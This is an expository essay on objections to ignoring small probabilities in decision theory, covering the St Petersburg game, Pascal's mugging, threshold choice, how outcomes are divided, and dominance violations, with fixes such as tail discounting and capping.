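# Objections to ignoring small probabilities in decision theory

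## What it means to ignore small probabilities, and why philosophers have proposed it

Decision theory studies how a rational person should choose when she does not know what her choices will lead to. Under its standard rule, a possibility with a tiny probability can settle a choice on its own if the stakes are high enough. To avoid this, some philosophers hold that once a probability is low enough, a person may, or even must, ignore the possibility. This view is called probability discounting, or Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested the idea in 1714. Risk analysts use a similar principle, called de minimis. Critics object that any cutoff is arbitrary and that the verdict depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They also object that the rule can fail to favour an option that is never worse than its rival and sometimes better, and that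 risks too small to count individually add up over many choices.

### Expected utility

Petra Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives the example of a donor choosing between two charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. In decision theory, a state is a way the world might be that does not depend on the donor's choice. In one state B's project would work, and in another it would not. An outcome is what results from an option in a given state. A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities.

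| | Project would work (1%) | Project would fail (99%) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charity B | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and here each life saved counts for one unit. The expected utility of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. B's expected utility is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore gives to B, although B will probably save nobody.

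Many people can accept that. But the same arithmetic also favours a Charity Z that has a probability of 10<sup>-26</sup> of saving 10<sup>27</sup> people, since the expected number saved is again ten. A donor who chose Charity Z would let one person die and would almost certainly save no one.

Two arguments still support maximising expected utility, as Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The first is that over a long run of similar gambles, the average gain is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility of a single gamble, so maximising expected utility looks like the best policy. The second is a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy a set of axioms, such as transitivity (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), chooses as if maximising expected utility.

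### Two cases that cause trouble

The St Petersburg game goes back to a letter of September 1713, the first in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. In the modern version a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip number *n*, she wins $2<sup>*n*</sup>. The probability of a first head on flip *n* is 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>, so every possible length of the game adds exactly one dollar to the expected winnings:

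$$\left(2\times\tfrac12\right)+\left(4\times\tfrac14\right)+\left(8\times\tfrac18\right)+\dots = 1+1+1+\dots$$

The sum grows without end, so a person who maximises expected money should pay any finite fee to play once. Yet she has a three in four chance of winning no more than $4. Bernoulli thought nobody of good sense would pay even 20 coins.

Gabriel Cramer in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 answered that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. This resolves the paradox when the prizes are in dollars, but not when they are worth 2<sup>*n*</sup> units of utility. Pointing out that no bank could honour the bet does not help much either. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's reply that the expected utility is still infinite if there is any probability above zero that the bank will keep its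 promise.

The problem also arises with finite payoffs. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would therefore give up one happy day for an expected 100. Because he maximises expected utility and sets no upper limit on utility, he hands over the wallet.

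The philosopher Peter Baumann has objected that Pascal's confidence should fall faster than the promises grow. Perhaps it should, but that is a claim about evidence and not part of expected utility theory. Under that theory, anyone who doesn't lower his confidence fast enough has to pay.

### The rule as a procedure

Bernoulli's remedy, in a 1714 letter that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2023) quote in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, was that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The simplest way to turn this into a rule is naive discounting:

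1. Fix a threshold.
2. In each prospect, strike out every outcome whose probability is below the threshold.
3. Divide each remaining probability by their total, so that they again sum to one.
4. Choose the prospect with the highest expected utility on the new probabilities.

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000. In the St Petersburg game, this threshold keeps a first head on the thirteenth flip, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192, but excludes a first head on the fourteenth, at 1 in 16,384, and all later outcomes. The thirteen remaining outcomes each contribute a dollar to the expected value, and rescaling their probabilities adds a fraction of a cent, so the game is worth about $13. Much lower thresholds change this value little, raising it to about $19 at one in a million and about $29 at one in a billion.

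If we ignore the one-in-10-quadrillion chance in the mugger's offer, all that remains is the loss of a wallet. Charity Z's chance of success is also ignored, but Charity B's 1% chance still counts.

### Permission or requirement

The two best-known recent defenders of the idea disagree about how strong a claim to make. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rationality does not require anyone to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. On his view, every lottery has some positive probability threshold, and the agent *need not* consider outcomes that fall below it. The threshold can differ between lotteries, so he is not committed to a single threshold that would permit ignoring half a million separate one-in-a-million events.

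He argues that any norm that names an exact value must allow some tolerance, because no practical norm can require infinite precision. A carpenter told to cut a board to one metre has followed the instruction even if the board is a fraction of a millimetre off. Decision theory already includes a norm to ignore outcomes of probability zero. Since a probability cannot be negative, the tolerance for this norm runs from zero up to some small positive number. Someone who ignores every outcome with a probability in that range has therefore satisfied the norm.

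Nicholas Smith's main target is the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game in which the player wins 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* if the first head comes on an odd flip and pays 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* if it comes on an even one. The expected utility is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, a series whose total depends on the order of the terms. If one cuts the series off after thirteen flips, the total is about 0.73 in any order.

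Merely permitting people to ignore small probabilities may not be enough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Nicholas Smith's view, someone who chooses not to ignore them can still pay a fortune for the St Petersburg game without being irrational. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, adds that on the reading Smith prefers, the threshold for a lottery with finitely many outcomes is always below the probability of the least likely one. The rule therefore helps with infinite games but not with Pascal's mugging, which has finitely many outcomes.

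Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the stronger view that we *should* discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities at stake. He argues that in cases like the two above, people who maximise expected utility will very probably end up "poor and on death's door", and needlessly so. A defender of expected utility will contest the word "needlessly", since the money did buy a chance of something enormous. Even if maximisers do go wrong, it takes a further argument to show that they should discount small probabilities rather than, say, put a ceiling on utility.

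The de minimis principle comes from risk management. Martin Smith traces the term to the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, which means that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The principle separates risks to take seriously from risks that one may legitimately ignore. It uses a threshold, as Nicholas Smith's and Monton's views do, and its permissive wording is closer to Nicholas Smith's view than to Monton's. But it deals with risks of harm, whereas the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging involve tiny chances of gain. It also doesn't have to be a repair to expected utility theory, since a regulator can use it simply to decide which hazards deserve attention. Some versions call for treating small risks differently rather than ignoring them.

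### Why the idea appeals

Ignoring small probabilities is attractive partly because the long-run argument for expected utility fails in exactly the cases where discounting applies. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* considers a deal with a 10<sup>-21</sup> chance of paying off. If someone took one such deal every second for 60 years, she would take about 1.9 billion, and the probability that none ever paid would be 0.999999999998. Her average payoff would almost certainly never get near the expectation. However, the argument from axioms does not depend on repetition, so this point does not affect it.

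Ignoring small probabilities also doesn't require changing how we value outcomes. The main alternative is to set an upper bound on utility, so that beyond some point additional goods add very little. That may be tolerable for money or even for years of one's own life, but it is harder to accept that saving another million people matters less because a great many are already safe. Someone who ignores small probabilities can count every life equally and deny only that remote chances of saving lives matter.

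Ignoring small probabilities also matches how people behave. They ignore small risks every day, and most would send the mugger away without calculating anything. Wilkinson thinks this counts for little, because people also ignore risks that nobody should. He cites experiments in which many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. People may still be right to ignore a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, but their habit is poor evidence for any particular threshold.

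### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

The best reason to take discounting seriously may be that every alternative is also hard to believe. Beckstead and Thomas show this with the story of a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>. The offers continue, and each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%.

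| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 0.997 |
| 9,205 | 10<sup>9,205</sup> | just above 1 in 10,000 |
| 9,206 | 10<sup>9,206</sup> | just below 1 in 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | below 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Every deal looks better than the one before, and after 50,000 of them the man dies that night, all but certainly. Beckstead and Thomas generalise the story into a choice between three unwelcome properties:

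- A theory is *reckless* if, for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite payoff such that the tiny chance of it is better than the first payoff for sure.
- A theory is *timid* if, however strictly one defines a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability for which no finite increase in the payoff would make the swap an improvement.
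- A theory is *non-transitive* if on it A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof starts with a certain payoff and assumes that timidity is false. Then, on some definition of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always more than makes up for a slight drop in probability. So there is a better prospect with a slightly lower probability, a still better one with a slightly lower probability again, and so on. Finitely many slight drops can lower the probability from 1 to any positive level. If each drop is 0.1% of the current probability, *k* drops leave 0.999<sup>*k*</sup>, which approaches zero as *k* grows. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the certain payoff, so recklessness is true.

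Expected utility theory is reckless if utility has no upper bound and timid if it has one. Discounting small probabilities is also timid. Suppose the man in the story values years equally and discounts naively, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He accepts 9,205 swaps, because each multiplies his expected years by 9.99. He then refuses the next, and would refuse it however large a finite number of years the devil offered, because its probability is below the threshold and he ignores the payoff. By the time he refuses, he has a 99.99% chance of dying that night.

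*Some thoughts on fanaticism* attributes to Monton a version in which the weight given to a probability decreases smoothly to zero as the probability falls toward the threshold. This makes the drop at the threshold less abrupt, but the theory is still timid, because a probability just above the threshold keeps some weight and one just below it has none.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes choices here depend on places that nobody here can affect. Their case is easy to adapt to naive discounting at 1 in 10,000. Suppose *n* people will live in a distant galaxy if state 1 obtains, whatever anyone on Earth does, and that state 1 has a probability *p* just under the threshold. On Earth there are two options. The first creates *n* lives in state 2, whose probability *q* is less than a trillionth of *p*. The second creates *N* lives in state 1, where *N* is a trillion times *n*.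 The second surely looks better: a trillion times as many lives, with over a trillion times the probability. But these are the totals for the universe:

| | State 1 (*p*) | State 2 (*q*) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | *n* | *n* | 0 |
| Second option | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |

If *q* is just large enough for *p* + *q* to reach the threshold, a discounter who groups outcomes by the total number of lives counts the *n* lives in the first option but ignores the *n* + *N* lives in the second, and so prefers the first. If the distant galaxy were empty, he would ignore both.

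Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that any sure finite good is worse than some chance of a large enough finite good, however small that chance is. He grants that this is deeply counterintuitive, but argues that those who deny it must accept worse consequences, including judgements that depend on their beliefs about distant events and judgements they know they would abandon if they learned more.

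## Where the threshold falls and what counts as one possibility

Anyone who ignores small probabilities has to decide how small is small enough. Kosonen records three proposals. In the eighteenth century, Buffon set the threshold at the probability that a man of 56 will die within the next day, because reasonable people usually give that risk no thought. The Marquis de Condorcet, in the same century, used the difference between the risks that a man of 47 and a man of 37 will die in the next 24 hours, which he thought too small to worry anyone. Monton based his threshold on the St Petersburg game. According to Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, he would pay $50 to play if each extra dollar were worth as much to him as the last, so he sets his threshold at the level that makes the game worth $50.

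| | Threshold | Longest game that counts | Price of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | 13 flips (1 in 8,192) | about $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | 17 flips (1 in 131,072) | about $17 |
| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 flips (about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion) | about $50 |

The price of the game changes much less than the threshold does, but in other cases the choice of threshold matters far more. For example, Monton has to weigh a one-in-a-million risk of death, while Buffon and Condorcet can ignore it because it falls below their thresholds.

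The reasons behind these numbers are weak. That people ignore a risk of 1 in 10,000 doesn't show that they should, or that they should start paying attention at 1 in 9,000. Buffon's figure also depends on his choice to measure the risk over a day. If he had chosen an hour, the same man's risk would have given him a threshold of about 1 in 240,000. Monton's method uses the price of the game to fix the threshold, so the threshold can't also explain why that price is right. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that Alan Hájek was sceptical of working backwards in this way when he criticised discounting in 2014.

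Monton accepts that no single threshold is correct for everybody and that, within reason, each person has her own. That seems fair for a gambler deciding what a game is worth to her, but Kosonen finds it less plausible in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better, not which one somebody prefers.

### Just above the threshold

Suppose we let everyone choose a threshold, and someone chooses 1 in 100,000. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if utility has no upper limit, then for any sure finite good, she will still prefer a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of some larger finite good. If she values lives equally, she will give up the certainty of saving a million people for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of saving 100 billion, because the expected number saved is 1.1 million. The probability that she saves nobody is 99.9989%. Anyone who objects to this sort of gamble at 1 in 100,000 will hardly find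 it acceptable at 1.1 in 100,000.

Kosonen concludes that no threshold rules out all the objectionable long shots and only those. Monton's threshold lets Pascal ignore Bostrom's mugger, whom he believes with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. But if Pascal had found the mugger ten times as credible, the probability would have been above the threshold, and he would have handed over his wallet. A threshold of 1 in 50 would rule out both cases, but it would also rule out Charity B's 1% chance of saving 1,000 people.

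One might reply that the threshold is vague, like the boundary of baldness. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this may help, because it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. The discounter then doesn't have to name an exact number. However, Mitchell Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that a vague threshold is still a cutoff. On the standard treatments of vagueness that keep classical logic, there is definitely some number of hairs at which one more makes a bald person not bald, though no particular number is definitely the one. Likewise, there is definitely some point at which an arbitrarily small drop in probability makes a possibility stop counting. Vagueness also doesn't help with probabilities that are clearly above the threshold but still tiny.

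### Estimates too rough to use

Nicholas Smith's argument from tolerance was meant to show that we can harmlessly ignore probabilities within some margin above zero, wherever exactly that margin ends. Hayley Clatterbuck, writing for Rethink Priorities, worries that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. A builder can explain why a board may be two millimetres too wide, for instance by pointing out that the fittings work equally well at that width. Smith similarly needs to explain why the difference between zero and a small probability doesn't matter to a decision.

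Hájek's 2014 paper also distinguishes between two possible roles for decision theory: describing an ideally rational agent and determining what we can hold actual people responsible for. Tolerance fits the second role much better. An ideal agent could use exact probabilities, so the limits of human precision would give her no reason to ignore any of them.

Clatterbuck's own defence of discounting starts from those limits. She separates known chances, such as a fair coin's, from probabilities that express our uncertainty about what the world is like. We often can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero on our evidence, just as we can't distinguish a board 10.4 cm wide from one 10.6 cm wide with a ruler marked in centimetres. She argues that in such cases we may treat the probability as zero when we decide.

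Monton gives an example in which a decision depends on such differences. Suppose the wallet holds $1, and its owner thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a mugger will give her $1 billion for it. If she refuses, a second mugger might come along and offer $2 billion. If the probability of that is above 1 in 2 billion, she should keep the wallet for him, but nobody has evidence that could settle whether it is. Monton adds that when we make life-changing decisions, we should prefer ones that a tiny adjustment in our probabilities would not overturn. But a tiny adjustment can overturn a discounter's decision too, if it moves a possibility across the threshold.

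This is the best answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since the threshold now depends on how good the evidence is and can differ from one question to the next. It has limits, most of which Clatterbuck admits:

- It doesn't apply to the St Petersburg game, where every probability is known. She leaves open whether we should ever ignore known chances.
- Some arbitrariness remains, because we still have to decide how rough an estimate must be before we may drop it.
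- Rough evidence does not single out zero. If the evidence says only that a probability lies between zero and 1 in 900 million, one could just as well use the middle of the range or the top.

She thinks the last point is most serious when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a missile's chance of stopping an asteroid that will otherwise end all life lies somewhere in that range. Letting the asteroid hit is much worse than wasting a missile, so she would act on a higher figure. But then whether a probability counts depends partly on the stakes, whereas Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should discount small probabilities whatever the stakes. A mugger could exploit this dependence by promising more. Clatterbuck finds rounding down more acceptable when there are remote possibilities both for and against an act, as there are once we remember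 the second mugger.

### What counts as one outcome

So far the examples have assumed that we know which possibility to compare with the threshold. Suppose an operation carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and the patient's threshold is 1 in 100,000. If she treats death as one possibility, its probability is a hundred times the threshold, so she has to take it into account. But if she divides it into 1,000 ways of dying, each with a probability of 1 in a million, every one is below the threshold. Under naive discounting she ignores all 1,000, rescales the probability of survival from 0.999 to 1, and treats the operation as perfectly safe.

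Only the description of the operation has changed. Any risk, however large, can be divided in the same way into possibilities small enough to ignore, and so can any chance of a benefit. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether an even chance of ten happy years is one outcome or a great many, one for each way those years might go. On the second description, a discounter would be indifferent to the offer, which is plainly wrong.

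The main reply is that two outcomes are distinct only if the agent prefers one to the other. The patient presumably doesn't care which of the 1,000 complications kills her, so they count as one outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which she can't ignore. But if she cares even slightly, perhaps because some deaths hurt more than others, the complications count as separate outcomes again, each improbable enough to ignore, and she ignores them all.

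Barrington gives a case in which the differences between outcomes plainly matter. Two commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.004 probability of going astray, and both ignore outcomes with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians inside. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people inside or one with 101. Since 99 deaths are better than 101, these count as two distinct outcomes, each with a probability of 0.002, and Doris ignores both. She is therefore permitted to fire and Boris is not, though both tests have the same probability of disaster and the same expected number of deaths.

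The reply fails when every outcome has a different value. Kosonen imagines a dart with an infinitely thin tip, thrown at a board on which each point carries a different prize. The probability of hitting any particular point may be zero. The player prefers one of any two prizes to the other, so no two points count as the same outcome. Every outcome is therefore below the threshold, and no probabilities are left to rescale. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any positive threshold is still too high. Expected utility theory can handle this case by averaging over the whole board with an integral.

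Kosonen mentions the reply that such cases are rare in practice. However, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 already fails on a board with a million equally likely patches, each with its own prize. The player could lower her threshold until the patches count, but Barrington shows how this can go wrong. A third commander, Morris, has the same threshold of 0.003, and his missile's probability of going astray is just below it, so he may fire. Now someone offers him one of 1,000 different prizes if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome then has a probability of about 0.001, so Morris would ignore every outcome unless he lowered his threshold. Once he does, the risk to civilians counts too, and he may no longer fire, even though the only change is a bonus for success.

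Tail discounting gets round these problems by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends.

### Dividing by states

Another response is to apply the threshold to states instead of outcomes. States can also be divided as finely as one likes, so the discounter needs a rule for grouping them. The natural rule is to treat two states as the same when each option being compared has equally good results in both. But the grouping then depends on which options are being compared.

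Kosonen illustrates the consequences of this with a machine that picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. The threshold is 0.02, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| | Number 1 (1%) | Number 2 (1%) | Numbers 3 to 100 (98%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $20.00 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 | $10.99 |

1. Compare A with B. Numbers 1 and 2 give the same results, so they form one state with a probability of 0.02. That is not below the threshold, so it counts. A is worth $20 and B is worth $10, and **A is better than B**.
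2. Compare B with C. Number 1 now stands alone, with a probability of 0.01, and the discounter ignores it. On every other number B pays $10 and C pays $1, so **B is better than C**.
3. Compare A with C. On number 1 they pay the same, and on number 2 they don't, so these are separate states with a probability of 0.01 each. The discounter ignores both. On the remaining numbers A pays nothing and C pays $1, so **C is better than A**.

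With all three on offer, whichever option she considers, another is better. Expected utility theory simply ranks A first, C second and B last.

The discounter could avoid the cycle by grouping states once for the whole menu. With all three options present, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so she ignores both and ranks B first for its sure $10. But if someone withdraws C, which she was not going to choose, numbers 1 and 2 merge again and she switches from B to A. A third method, comparing each option separately with doing nothing, gives a stable ranking but can put an option above one that is never worse and sometimes better.

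### Differences inside the ignored region

Even if there were a correct threshold and a correct way to divide possibilities, a discounter would still overlook differences between the possibilities she ignores. Barrington describes a clinician who disregards risks below 1 in 500,000. One vaccine dose in 100 million is defective and kills the patient. Adding a certain chemical turns the dose pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier, so the pink dose has a 1 in 1 million chance of killing the patient. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the clear dose.

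She could let ignored risks break ties, which gives the right answer here. But if the pink dose is a cent cheaper, there is no tie, and she will use it to save the cent.

She could instead move the threshold to 1 in 50 million, between the two risks. Barrington supposes that she has a duty not to kill which no benefit can outweigh, so she must reject any dose whose risk she doesn't ignore. With the new threshold, she rejects the pink dose and prefers the clear one to no vaccination. Then a blue dose becomes available, with a risk of 1 in a billion. To rank it above the clear dose, she has to lower the threshold again, to below 1 in 100 million. That rules out the clear dose too, so she now prefers no vaccination to it. Adding the blue dose has reversed her ranking of the clear dose and no vaccination, although it changed neither option.

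A discounter also disregards how bad an ignored outcome would be. Most drivers ignore the chance of hitting someone on the way to work. Suppose a car contains a device that would set off every nuclear warhead in the world if its driver hit anyone. A discounter who ignores the chance of hitting someone is as willing to drive this car as an ordinary one. If the chance is above the threshold, she can take the greater harm into account, unless, like Barrington's absolutist, she already treats one death as infinitely bad.

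Barrington's last objection concerns side bets. A man has promised not to play the trumpet while his housemate is at home, which happens on one random night a year. He ignores probabilities below 1 in 350, so he disregards the 1-in-365 chance that his housemate is home tonight, and he plays. A billionaire friend then offers him a bet that pays $1 billion if the housemate is at home and costs a cent if not. The bet is worth about $2.7 million on average, but because the man treats winning as impossible, he sees it as a certain loss of a cent.

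He might use one threshold for playing and a lower one for betting. Suppose the friend then offers him a gold trumpet and a silver one, equally good, where playing the gold one also means accepting the bet. If he ignores the chance that his housemate is at home, playing gold is the same to him as playing silver and losing a cent. If he considers that chance only for the gold trumpet, he counts the broken promise against gold but not against silver. Either way he prefers silver, even though gold gives him the same music and an excellent bet.

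How much this should worry a discounter depends on her threshold. Refusing the bet is absurd if the threshold is 1 in 350, but if it is 1 in 2 quadrillion, she is refusing to pay a cent for a remote chance of an enormous prize, which is what discounters set out to defend.

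## Dominance: options that are never worse and sometimes better

A discounter who turns down a long shot can usually defend her choice by pointing to its price, even if that was only a cent, but not when the long shot is free. Suppose one ticket pays $1 million in some very improbable state and nothing otherwise, while a second ticket pays nothing in any state. If the probability is below her threshold, a naive discounter ignores the million, treats both tickets as worthless, and is indifferent between them.

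One option statewise dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one possible state. According to the principle of statewise dominance, the dominating option is better. The first ticket dominates the second, so naive discounting violates the principle.

Statewise dominance is much harder to give up than expected utility theory. It doesn't depend on probabilities or on how much risk a person should accept, so people who are averse to risk or who put a ceiling on utility can still accept it. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, quoted by Kosonen, argues for keeping it because we compare prospects in order to end up with better outcomes, and we can use dominance to see directly which option will do that.

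### Two paints for a playground

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson, 2020) describes how the problem could arise in practice. A risk analyst has to rank paints for a playground by their health risks. Two of the paints are identical, except that one causes cancer in children with an extremely rare genetic condition. In state 3 below, a child with the condition comes to the playground. The numbers are utilities.

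| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 (below the threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe paint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky paint | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the analyst ignores state 3, she ranks the paints equal. Yet if they cost the same and are equally easy to buy, she could remove the risk just by choosing the safe one. Both paints may be safe enough for a regulator to allow their sale, but the analyst's job was to rank them, and she has left out the only difference between them.

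### Using ignored outcomes to break ties

An obvious repair is to let ignored outcomes break ties, as the clinician could with her vaccine doses. If two options are equal once the improbable outcomes are removed, the discounter compares their ordinary expected utilities. She then prefers the safe paint to the risky one, and the ticket that might pay $1 million to the one that can't.

Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. In her example the threshold is 0.03, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

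| | State 1 (49%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) | State 4 (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B pays $90 more than A in state 2 and the same in every other state, so B dominates A. But look at what the discounter does with each option:

- A has a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100. She strikes out the $100 and divides by the remaining 0.99, which gives (0.50 × 10) / 0.99, or about 5.05.
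- B has a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. She strikes out the $100 again and divides by 0.98, which gives (0.49 × 10) / 0.98, or exactly 5.

She prefers A. Since the scores differ, she never gets as far as the tie-breaker.

Kosonen traces the result to the rescaling. When the discounter ignores A's $100, she spreads the probability of state 3 over states 1, 2 and 4. When she ignores B's $100, she spreads the probability of states 2 and 3 over states 1 and 4. B's chance of paying nothing therefore rises to 50%, while A's rises only to about 49.5%. But A would still score higher without the rescaling, with 5 to B's 4.9. The underlying problem is that she removes different states from the two options. She counts state 2 for A, where it pays $10, but ignores it for B, where it pays $100.

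Comparing each option separately with doing nothing fails here for the same reason. This method removes state 3 from A and states 2 and 3 from B, which again gives scores of 5.05 and 5.

She could instead remove states 2 and 3 from both options. A and B would then tie at 5, and B would win the tie. But this is the method of dividing by states, which led to a cycle in the case of the random number machine. It also violates stochastic dominance, a principle similar to statewise dominance that compares chances instead of states. By stochastic dominance, one prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of winnings, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

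To show the violation, Kosonen makes A's payments depend on one coin and B's on another. Each option pays $10 on heads, nothing on tails and $100 if its coin lands on its edge. A's coin has a 50% chance of heads and a 1% chance of landing on its edge, and B's has 49% and 2%. Both options give a 51% chance of at least $10, and B gives twice the chance of $100, so B stochastically dominates A. But every state in which either coin lands on its edge has a probability of 1% or less, so the discounter ignores it. In the remaining states, A's coin is slightly more likely to land heads than B's, so she prefers A.

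### Trimming the ends

Tail discounting, the version that Beckstead and Thomas formulate, avoids these results. An outcome is in the lower tail if the probability of getting it or something worse is below the threshold, and in the upper tail if the probability of getting it or something better is below the threshold. The discounter ignores both tails, except to break ties. If an outcome lies across the edge of a tail, she ignores just enough of its probability to bring the tail's total up to the threshold.

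We can think of each of Kosonen's options as 100 lottery tickets laid out from worst to best. A has 49 tickets worth nothing, 50 worth $10 and one worth $100. B has 49 worth nothing, 49 worth $10 and two worth $100. With a threshold of 0.03, the discounter ignores three tickets at each end. Both options then have 46 tickets worth nothing and 48 worth $10, so they tie, and B wins on the tie-breaker.

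Tail discounting always respects dominance. If B is never worse than A, and each option's tickets are lined up from worst to best, then every B ticket is at least as good as the A ticket in the same position. Tail discounting removes the same positions from both lines, so B's remaining tickets are still at least as good as A's.

Kosonen also describes a version that caps extreme outcomes instead of removing them. The discounter treats a very large gain as if it were only the best gain she has a non-negligible chance of reaching. She multiplies the smallest possible gain by the probability of gaining at least that much. For each larger gain, she adds the increase over the previous one, multiplied by the probability of gaining at least the larger amount, and stops once that probability is below the threshold. She treats losses the same way.

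In the example, both options have a 51% chance of paying at least $10, which contributes 0.51 × 10 = 5.1. The next step, from $10 to $100, has a probability of 1% with A and 2% with B. Both are below the threshold, so she stops there. The options tie at 5.1, so she compares their ordinary expected utilities, which are 0.50 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 6 for A and 0.49 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 6.9 for B.

| | A | B | Preferred option |
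|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | 5.05 | 5.00 | A |
| Tail discounting | 5.11 | 5.11 | B, on the tie-breaker |
| Capping | 5.10 | 5.10 | B, on the tie-breaker |
| No discounting | 6.00 | 6.90 | B |

*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) reaches a similar proposal from a different starting point. It imagines a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some very large number and pays that many dollars. As with Kosonen's dartboard, every outcome is so improbable that a naive discounter ignores them all and has nothing left to evaluate. Pruss would replace the values at both ends with cut-off values, applying half of the threshold to each end. If there are 1,000 numbers, from −1 to 998, and the threshold is 1%, the five lowest prizes become $4, the five highest become $993, and the game is still worth $498.50. With a threshold of 3%, he would replace at most 1.5%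 at each end, so B keeps its 2% chance of $100 and scores 6.9 to A's 5.1. But his version can still need a tie-breaker, since both options score 5.1 with a threshold of 4%.

Capping also requires the discounter to decide what counts as a gain. Kosonen considers a gamble with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 99% chance of gaining $10, where the alternative is a sure $1. The threshold is 2%. If the discounter measures changes from her present position, she ignores the loss and takes the gamble. But suppose she has $2,000 and measures her total wealth. She is then certain to end up with at least $1,000, so ending up with exactly $1,000 no longer counts as extreme. The gamble is worth $1,000 + 0.99 × $1,010 = $1,999.90, against $2,001 for the sure dollar, so she turns it down, though she would have taken it if she had no savings.

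### Cibinel's dilemma

Tail discounting and capping answer the objection from dominance, although a trader can still exploit people who use them by offering a well-chosen series of trades. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Pietro Cibinel (2023) raises another difficulty. Some lotteries, like Pruss's game, consist entirely of improbable outcomes that nobody should ignore, so the discounter needs a procedure for distinguishing these outcomes from the ones she wants to ignore. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of expected utility theory or produces cyclic preferences. He argues that this dilemma applies to tail discounting too, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid it.

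Kosonen gives an example in which tail discounting becomes fanatical. Suppose Pascal thinks there is a 1% chance of an afterlife worth 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Bostrom's mugger then offers him the same reward with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Because Pascal already has a fair chance of an outcome that good, it is no longer in the upper tail, which tail discounting ignores. The offer therefore adds 100 expected happy days, and Pascal hands over his wallet. If he were an atheist, the reward would be in the ignored tail and he would keep his wallet.

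We can avoid this result by measuring gains and losses relative to what Pascal would otherwise have, because the mugger then offers only a tiny chance of a gain. But Kosonen notes that capping this way must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

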